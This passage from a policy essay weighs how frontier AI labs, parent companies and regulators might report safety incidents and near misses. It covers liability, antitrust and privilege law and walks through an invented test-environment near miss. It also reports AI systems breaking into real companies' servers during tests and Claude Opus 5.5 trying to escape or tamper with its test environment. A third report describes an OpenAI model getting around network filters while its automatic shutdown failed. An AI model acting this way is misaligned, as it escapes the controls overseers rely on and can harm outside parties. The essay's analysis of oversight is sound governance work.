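The Frontier Model Forum disagrees with GovAI's first recommendation and wants precise thresholds or categories of harm, partly because companies will interpret a vague definition differently, making their reports impossible to compare. The Forum also wants the companies that must report to help write the definitions. These companies understand the technology best, but if they alone wrote the definitions, they could easily exclude break-ins like those of 2026.

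Hoefer explains that near misses are worth reporting because they can reveal what keeps almost failing, while an accident reveals something that failed once. The Forum does not dispute this, but it disagrees with GovAI about whether companies would share near misses without a legal duty.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that many would not. New York State's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, according to CSET. A national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, collected only 176 from the state in a similar period. Part of the gap is probably because the voluntary system covers only death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. But participation was also low in another voluntary programme, for which only 103 providers had registered in a country with 6,129 hospitals.

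CSET also compares 42 crashes that NHTSA investigated between 2016 and 2021 with 522 it recorded in the two years after it made reporting compulsory for automated vehicles. This comparison is weaker because an agency investigates only some of the crashes it hears about.

CSET concludes that no single kind of reporting is enough. It proposes requiring companies to report certain incidents, letting other people and organisations report voluntarily, and giving the public a separate channel. One authority would set minimum standards for all three, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents. Without common standards, reporting requirements can multiply and overlap, as they have in American cybersecurity, where Wei and Heim count at least 45 across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates.

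A corporate group could reduce the conflict between GovAI and the Forum by filtering reports before they reach the regulator. A lab would report every near miss to its parent company, which would send the regulator the serious ones and any that keep recurring. Pesticide reporting in the United States works in a similar way, with local, state and national systems passing information up a chain. This depends on the parent filtering honestly, so the regulator would need the right to inspect what the parent held back.

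### Choices for a parent company

Wei and Heim identify seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. They developed these with governments in mind, but a parent company faces the same choices. The last column below gives a suggestion for each.

| Dimension | Options | A workable choice for a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Learning; a separate team handles discipline |
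| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Any employee or contractor submits; a named safety team receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three, since the person reporting may not know which it is |
| Level of risk | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm | Near misses and harm, plus hazards in systems that several labs share |
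| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with anonymity for those who want it |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Warnings to affiliates and an audit of the lab |

The hardest choice is whether the policy should aim for learning, accountability or both. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both, because people who expect punishment don't volunteer information. A parent company that wants both should keep them separate, as American aviation does by having NASA collect reports. For example, HR should not issue a warning to an employee for reporting a near miss to the safety team.

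Wei and Heim suggest a quick first report that companies can amend later, but timing is not one of the framework's seven dimensions. The framework also treats a company as a single actor, so it doesn't address whose knowledge counts within a group.

### Getting rivals to contribute

Competitors have less reason than affiliates to warn each other. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. Developers would tell each other about incidents, near misses and safety measures, but would give details of how they train their models only to the government.

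This rule deals with companies that would otherwise receive warnings without contributing any. But a developer could satisfy it by contributing trivial reports, and a reckless newcomer that contributed nothing would miss the warnings it needed most. An urgent warning about a shared fault should probably go to everyone exposed to the fault, whatever they have contributed.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. In the inequality, the deposit is a penalty that the scheme has already collected, which makes it more credible than a fine a company might contest for years. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as good faith. Kolt and colleagues would add legal safe harbours if governments made such reporting part of a regulatory system.

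American lawmakers are considering different approaches, including a bill introduced in June that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such a rule depends on what a model can do, so it could produce a warning before any failure. It would not necessarily reveal an open network connection in a contractor's test environment.

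Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that would require outside evaluators to review each large developer regularly. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relying on a Politico report, says these evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. Their reports would therefore reach the government without going through local management. The developer could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result.

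However, the trigger is very high. It requires a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the labs have recently disclosed caused damage on that scale. According to Baker Botts, the draft would also make developers report major safety incidents themselves and would override some state laws on incident reporting.

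### One near miss, three sets of rules

An invented example shows why it matters where a report goes. Marlow is the parent company of Alder, an AI lab. Alder tests its models in an environment run by a contractor, Quay. A rival lab, Birch, uses the same environment and plans to run a test there on day 10.

On day 0, Alder's agent is supposed to attack a fictional company. Quay has left the environment connected to the internet by mistake, and a real company has the same name. The agent writes a command to log in to the real company's server with a guessed password, but the test reaches its time limit before the command runs, so nobody is harmed. An Alder engineer reads the log the next day and tells the lab's manager, who hopes to release the model on day 20.

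The middle column assumes a legal duty to report a near miss within 72 hours, which is broader than any duty an American state has adopted. California, New York and Illinois would not require a report here, because the agent hurt nobody and did not deceive Alder. Under their laws, events would unfold as in the first column.

| Day | No duty | Duty to the regulator only | Duty that also runs up and across |
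|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer tells the manager | The engineer tells the manager; Alder's clock starts | The engineer tells the manager; the clock starts for the whole group |
| 2 | The manager asks Quay for a stricter setup without explaining why | Same | Alder sends Marlow a half-page report and tells Quay about the open connection |
| 3 | Quay changes the setup for Alder only | Same | Quay warns every client that used the environment; Birch postpones its test |
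| 4 | Nothing | Alder reports to the regulator on time | Alder reports to the regulator; Marlow's safety team begins reading raw logs |
| 6 | Nothing | The report waits for an analyst | Marlow finds two earlier tests with the same open connection |
| 8 | Nothing | An analyst reads the report and asks Alder about the cause | Quay closes the connection, and Marlow and Birch check the repair |
| 10 | Birch's agent enters the real company's server and copies records | Same | Birch's test is still on hold |
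| 12 | Nothing | Alder replies that it has fixed its own setup | Birch runs its test without incident |
| 30 | Birch discovers the break-in and tells the company | Same; Birch also reports to the regulator by day 33 | Marlow tells the engineer what it changed |
| 35 | Marlow reads about the break-in in the news | The regulator connects the two reports and contacts Quay | Alder sends the regulator a full account of the cause |

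Alder complies fully with the law in the middle column, but Birch's agent still breaks in. The regulator doesn't know who Quay's other clients are, and its analyst has no particular reason to ask. A quicker or more curious regulator could have prevented the break-in by calling Quay on day 5. A question on the reporting form about whether anyone else uses the failed system could help, but the three states' forms don't have to include one.

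Alder's report still lets the regulator see, on day 35, that two labs had the same problem, which neither lab would have known. That might prevent a third case, but it comes too late for the company whose records Birch's agent copied.

In the last column, the warning reaches Birch through Quay, so Alder never has to contact its competitor. Quay does not have to name Alder, although Birch may guess. However, Quay's contracts would have to require the warning. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at the NIST workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notice.

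All of this assumes that Alder's manager reports. Reporting has a cost of 10, while hiding a failure has an expected penalty of only 5 (a 0.1 chance of discovery times a penalty of 50), so the manager does better by keeping quiet, even if the law requires a report to the regulator. Marlow can change this with a trusted channel that raises the chance of discovery to 0.3 and an audit that catches one hidden failure in nine. Together they raise the chance to about 0.38 and the expected penalty to 19, which is more than the cost of reporting. Quay's warning to its clients would also make a failure harder to hide, because Quay has network records that Alder's manager cannot delete.

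The engineer matters more than any of these rules, because if nobody at Alder had read the log until day 12, Birch's agent would have broken in whichever of the three rules applied.

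## Limits of a duty to report

In the Alder example, the parent company Marlow prevented a break-in partly by reading its lab's logs. Reading them also created some legal risk for Marlow, because if a later test had harmed someone, that person's lawyers could have argued that Marlow helped to run the tests and should pay for the damage.

### Parents that get involved

The UK Supreme Court has considered this risk in two pollution cases. In Vedanta v Lungowe, 1,826 rural Zambians said that discharges from a copper mine had polluted their water since 2005, and sued both the mining company and its British parent, Vedanta. In Okpabi v Shell, about 42,500 Nigerians sued Royal Dutch Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary over oil spills. The court ruled in 2019 and 2021 respectively that each parent had an arguable case to answer in England, but it did not decide whether either was liable.

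Sheridan, Burgess and Swithinbank (2019) explain in *Vedanta Resources Plc & Anor v Lungowe & Ors* that owning a subsidiary gives a parent company the opportunity to manage the subsidiary's operations but no duty to do so. The parent's liability depends on how far it used that opportunity. Leigh Day, a law firm that represents claimants, lists four ways a parent can become liable. The examples on the right are invented.

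| What the parent does | How it might happen in an AI group |
|---|---|
| Manages the activity, alone or jointly | The parent's safety team decides when a lab may resume testing |
| Gives defective advice or issues defective group-wide policies | The parent's standard test setup leaves an internet connection open |
| Takes steps to implement group-wide policies | The parent trains the lab's staff and audits their logs |
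| Presents itself as supervising the subsidiary | The parent tells investors that it oversees safety at every lab |

Merely receiving a report is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, and what a parent knows can help a claimant indirectly. When Okpabi was before the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Sales, who had earlier dismissed Roche's appeal, dissented. He reasoned that the Shell group's knowledge of acute problems in Nigeria made it more likely that the parent would want direct control. The Supreme Court endorsed his approach, according to Gordon-Weeks and Muhlfeitova in *Okpabi and others v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another*. The court also stressed the importance of internal documents, and a claimant would ask to see incident reports and the parent's replies to them.

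A parent company might therefore prefer its labs not to report their failures to it. Sheridan and colleagues, who work for a commercial law firm, think that would be a poor reading of Vedanta, because active risk management protects a parent as well as exposing it to liability. The court also said that a parent that publicly claims to supervise a subsidiary may be liable even if it never does so. An AI company that advertises its safety oversight would find it hard to argue later that it had left everything to the lab.

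### Boards that never ask

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, takes nearly the opposite approach. Under the Caremark decision of 1996 and later rulings, directors breach their duty to the company if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to major risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety. Its minutes contained no sign that anyone had told the board about the warnings. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food safety rules and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court held that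 these measures did not replace oversight by the board and let the case proceed.

Safety is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Directors with no system for hearing about serious failures would therefore risk liability, although the risk is smaller at a conglomerate for which AI is a sideline. But shareholders must show bad faith, so even a modest reporting system will usually protect the directors. Any damages normally go to the company, not to the person its model harmed. And SpaceX is a Texas company, so Delaware law does not govern its directors' duties.

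English and Delaware law give parent companies conflicting incentives. A parent that never asks about failures reduces its exposure to English claimants but gives Delaware shareholders a reason to sue its directors. If it asks and then ignores what it hears, it may face claims from both. The sensible course for most parents is to receive the reports, act on the serious ones and accept some risk of being sued in England. Legislators could reduce that risk by specifying that receiving an incident report does not in itself show that a parent managed the activity, while keeping the parent responsible for how it responds.

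### When looking for failures costs more

A company may also have a financial reason not to look for violations. Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that strict liability can discourage companies from policing their own staff. Strict liability here means that a company pays for every violation the authorities discover, however hard it tried to prevent it.

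Suppose a company's employees commit ten violations a year and the authorities discover 10% of them. The company can expect 10 × 0.1 = 1 fine a year. It then starts monitoring its staff, which deters two of the violations. But monitoring also produces records that the authorities can use, so the chance of discovery rises to 20%. The company can now expect 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 fines a year. Monitoring has reduced violations but increased the expected fines, and the company also has to pay for the monitoring.

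When a company monitors its staff, it deters some violations but makes the rest more likely to be detected. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) calls these the deterrent effect and the liability enhancement effect. If monitoring doubles the chance of detection, it reduces the company's expected fines only when it prevents more than half of the violations. Raising the fine doesn't change this threshold, because it multiplies the expected fines with and without monitoring by the same factor. Arlen and Kraakman describe a trading firm whose records and recorded telephone calls gave the government evidence against it. An AI lab's test logs could also be used as evidence against the lab.

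Regular audits make a manager at Alder more likely to report a failure, but every failure the audits uncover may become evidence against Marlow. Marlow might therefore prefer not to have the audits.

Arlen and Kraakman propose charging a high fine and reducing it for companies that monitor, investigate and report. The reduced fine equals the harm a violation does, divided by the chance of discovering the violation. If each violation in the example does 10 units of harm, the reduced fine is 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50.

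| | No monitoring | Monitoring, full fine | Monitoring, reduced fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of discovery | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Fine for each discovered violation | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Expected fines | 100 | 160 | 80 |
| Cost of monitoring | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost to the company | 100 | 170 | 90 |

With the reduced fine, monitoring becomes the cheapest choice. The company still expects to pay 80, which equals the harm from its eight violations.

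Arlen (2022), in *Countering Capture*, applies the same principle to self-reporting. Companies will report misconduct only if they fare better by doing so, which requires both enormous penalties for silence and much lighter treatment for those that come forward. Authorities need these reports because they detect only a small fraction of misconduct themselves.

Somebody has to judge whether a company's monitoring was good enough, which is difficult. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to find equipment easier to assess than human effort. A regulator could check fairly easily that a lab had kept its logs and run an automated monitor on them, but it would struggle to tell whether the people reviewing the alerts had paid attention.

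The American state laws on frontier AI largely avoid the problem of fines, because they penalise developers for failing to report an incident rather than for having one. Developers still have reason to worry about lawsuits. A developer that never reads its logs may also never discover anything it has to report. A deadline for reviewing logs would remove the advantage of leaving them unread.

### Warning a competitor

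Companies that exchange information with rivals must consider competition law, which forbids them to coordinate prices, output or other commercial decisions. Competition law does little to restrict reporting within a corporate group, because American law treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single enterprise that can't conspire with itself, and EU law takes a similar view of companies under one parent's control.

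American courts generally judge an exchange of information between rivals by its purpose and its effect on competition. In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less advice on other kinds of sharing.

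The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting companies from antitrust law when they share signs of a cyber threat, or defences against one, for security purposes. The exemption would probably cover a warning about how an agent got into another company's server, but it would be much harder to apply to a warning about a model that had deceived its developer without attacking anything.

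The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November with a temporary extension. A further extension ran to 30 September 2026, so a company would need to confirm that Congress has renewed the Act before relying on it. A lapse removes the exemption but does not make every exchange illegal.

The EU has no equivalent exemption for AI safety. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors warn that even a single exchange of commercially sensitive information can break the law. Companies can defend an exchange whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition, provided they disclose only what they need to and customers get a fair share of the benefit.

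A report on a failed safeguard seldom needs to include commercially sensitive information. The antitrust risk comes from what a company might add. Alder could safely tell Birch that a contractor's test environment had an open internet connection. It should not add that it was delaying a release by six weeks, and it especially should not suggest that Birch do the same. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed the legal and technical arrangements for its members' exchange to comply with antitrust law, which suggests the risk is manageable, at least for companies that can afford the legal advice.

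### Privilege, personal data and state secrets

Lawyers often advise companies to share accounts of a failure with only a small group. In the United States, legal privilege can protect confidential communications with a lawyer, and some documents prepared for a lawsuit, from disclosure to the other side, but sharing them widely can weaken the claim to privilege. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had arranged for the work. The court thought the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

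The rules on legal privilege also differ between countries. In 2010 the EU's highest court refused to protect a company's emails with its in-house lawyer in a European Commission competition investigation. An in-house lawyer's memo that is protected from disclosure at an American head office may therefore lack that protection at the company's Brussels subsidiary.

However, privilege protects advice, not the underlying facts. A lab can send its parent a plain account of which system failed and when, and discuss blame in a separate memo. Some American states went further and made companies' own environmental audits privileged. Arlen and Kraakman counted at least 18 that had done so by the end of 1996, and they judged that these laws gave companies too little reason to monitor, investigate and report. Protecting an audit makes it less risky to conduct, but it doesn't reward the company for telling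 the authorities what the audit found.

Test logs and customer conversations can contain personal data such as names, addresses and medical details. The EU's data protection law restricts sending such data outside Europe, and it makes no general exception for transfers within a corporate group. Groups can use approved contracts or binding internal rules, but these take time to set up, so a parent should have them in place before an incident. A first warning can usually leave out personal details.

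Secrecy laws can be stricter. If a foreign parent owns an American company that does classified work, the US government may require a board of cleared American citizens to run it and keep classified information from the parent. China requires official approval before anyone gives data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency.

A parent can't override such laws with a group policy. It can ask the subsidiary to report that an incident has occurred and that the law prevents it from giving details, if even that is legal. It can also appoint someone with the necessary clearance to read the full report. American banks do something similar when they tell foreign affiliates about a suspicious customer but not about the report they filed. The parent still has to trust the subsidiary's judgement about what is secret.

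### Reports that could help an attacker

A good incident report explains how something went wrong, so some readers could use it to cause the same kind of failure again. A description of how a model got around its safeguards could help a hacker. An account of how it nearly helped someone make a pathogen could be more dangerous. The report may also reveal how a developer trains its models, which rivals would like to know.

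Keeping reports confidential reduces these risks, but a collection of confidential reports on dangerous failures is an attractive target for hackers. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used to collect security information from chemical plants, including the plants' assessments of their own weaknesses. The government had required the plants to supply much of this information. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken the data, but it could not rule out that they had seen it.

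Reports would be safer if each reader received only the information they can act on, such as which files an agent reached or which setting to change. Hardly anyone needs the exact prompts that bypassed a safeguard, and a developer could show those to government specialists in person instead of uploading them to a database.

Trade secrets deserve some protection, but companies can easily use them as an excuse to withhold information. A company that thinks a detail is too sensitive for a regulator could be required to say what kind of detail it has withheld and why. Piper Alderman notes a related problem in Australia, whose new law will have to reconcile proper scrutiny in outside evaluations with developers' concerns about commercially sensitive information.

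### Tens of thousands of episodes

In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving the two companies' models. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, these included both failed and successful attempts. Most had caused no harm outside the labs. Some came from tests in which the company deliberately tried to make a model misbehave.

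The number of reportable incidents depends heavily on what counts as one. In its first search of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real company's systems, or about one for every 47,000 runs. Attempts are far more common in some tests. In two evaluations that Claude Opus 5.5 could not complete without escaping its test environment, it tried to escape or tamper with that environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts.

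Suppose regulators received 30,000 reports and an analyst needed half an hour for each. Reading them would take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. A large AI company could easily pay for that, but a small state office could not, and the few reports that mattered might go unread for months. This is a strong objection to sending regulators a separate report of every failed attempt.

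This argument is weaker against collecting the information at all. A developer could report each actual breach individually and send a monthly count of failed attempts, grouped by model and type of test. A sudden rise in the count would be useful even if no single attempt was interesting. The regulator would also need to inspect a sample of the underlying cases, because companies could otherwise improve their figures by reclassifying cases.

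Filtering reports by severity can exclude incidents that matter to the people affected. OpenAI confirmed in September that it had found 53 instances in which images that users had uploaded ended up on image-hosting sites. A regulator looking for catastrophes would rightly give such a case low priority, but the users would still want to know. Notice to affected parties therefore needs a lower threshold than reports to a regulator.

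More reports don't guarantee a better response, because people can learn of an incident quickly and still lack a working way to stop it. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got around network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

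### Whether mandates discourage voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum worries that broad legal duties will make companies less willing to share early warnings voluntarily. Evidence from aviation suggests a mandate need not have this effect. American aircraft operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, yet pilots and others send NASA's voluntary system many thousands of reports a year about less serious events.

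A 2001 Danish law required aviation staff, including air traffic controllers, to report safety incidents, but kept the reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because the law introduced compulsion and protection together, nobody can say how much each contributed. But the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that compulsion alone discourages people from reporting.

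A case from medicine lends some support to the Forum's concern. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a former nurse, of criminally negligent homicide for giving a patient the wrong drug. She had promptly admitted the mistake, but federal inspectors found that her hospital had failed to report it to the state. Nursing organisations warned that the prosecution would discourage other nurses from being honest about errors. That seems likely, although unreported errors are hard to count. However, the nurses were frightened by the prosecution rather than by a duty to report.

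These examples suggest that people fear the consequences of reporting more than they object to the duty itself. But the examples are about individuals, and the Forum is mainly concerned with companies, which also worry about lawsuits and competitors. A company's lawyers might well tell it to say nothing to a rival if the conversation could trigger a reporting deadline.

A narrow rule could exempt a lab from reporting another lab's incident if it learned of the failure through a sharing scheme. The lab where the failure occurred would still have to report it, and the recipient would have to report only what it then found in its own systems. Australia already limits how some agencies can use certain cyber incident reports against the companies that supply them, and may extend similar protection to reports of AI incidents.

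The Forum's argument is also weaker because voluntary sharing did not clearly work in 2026. American law did not then require the Forum's members to report most such break-ins, and no public evidence shows that they used their agreement to warn each other about Irregular's test environment. A mandate may therefore have had little sharing of that kind to discourage.
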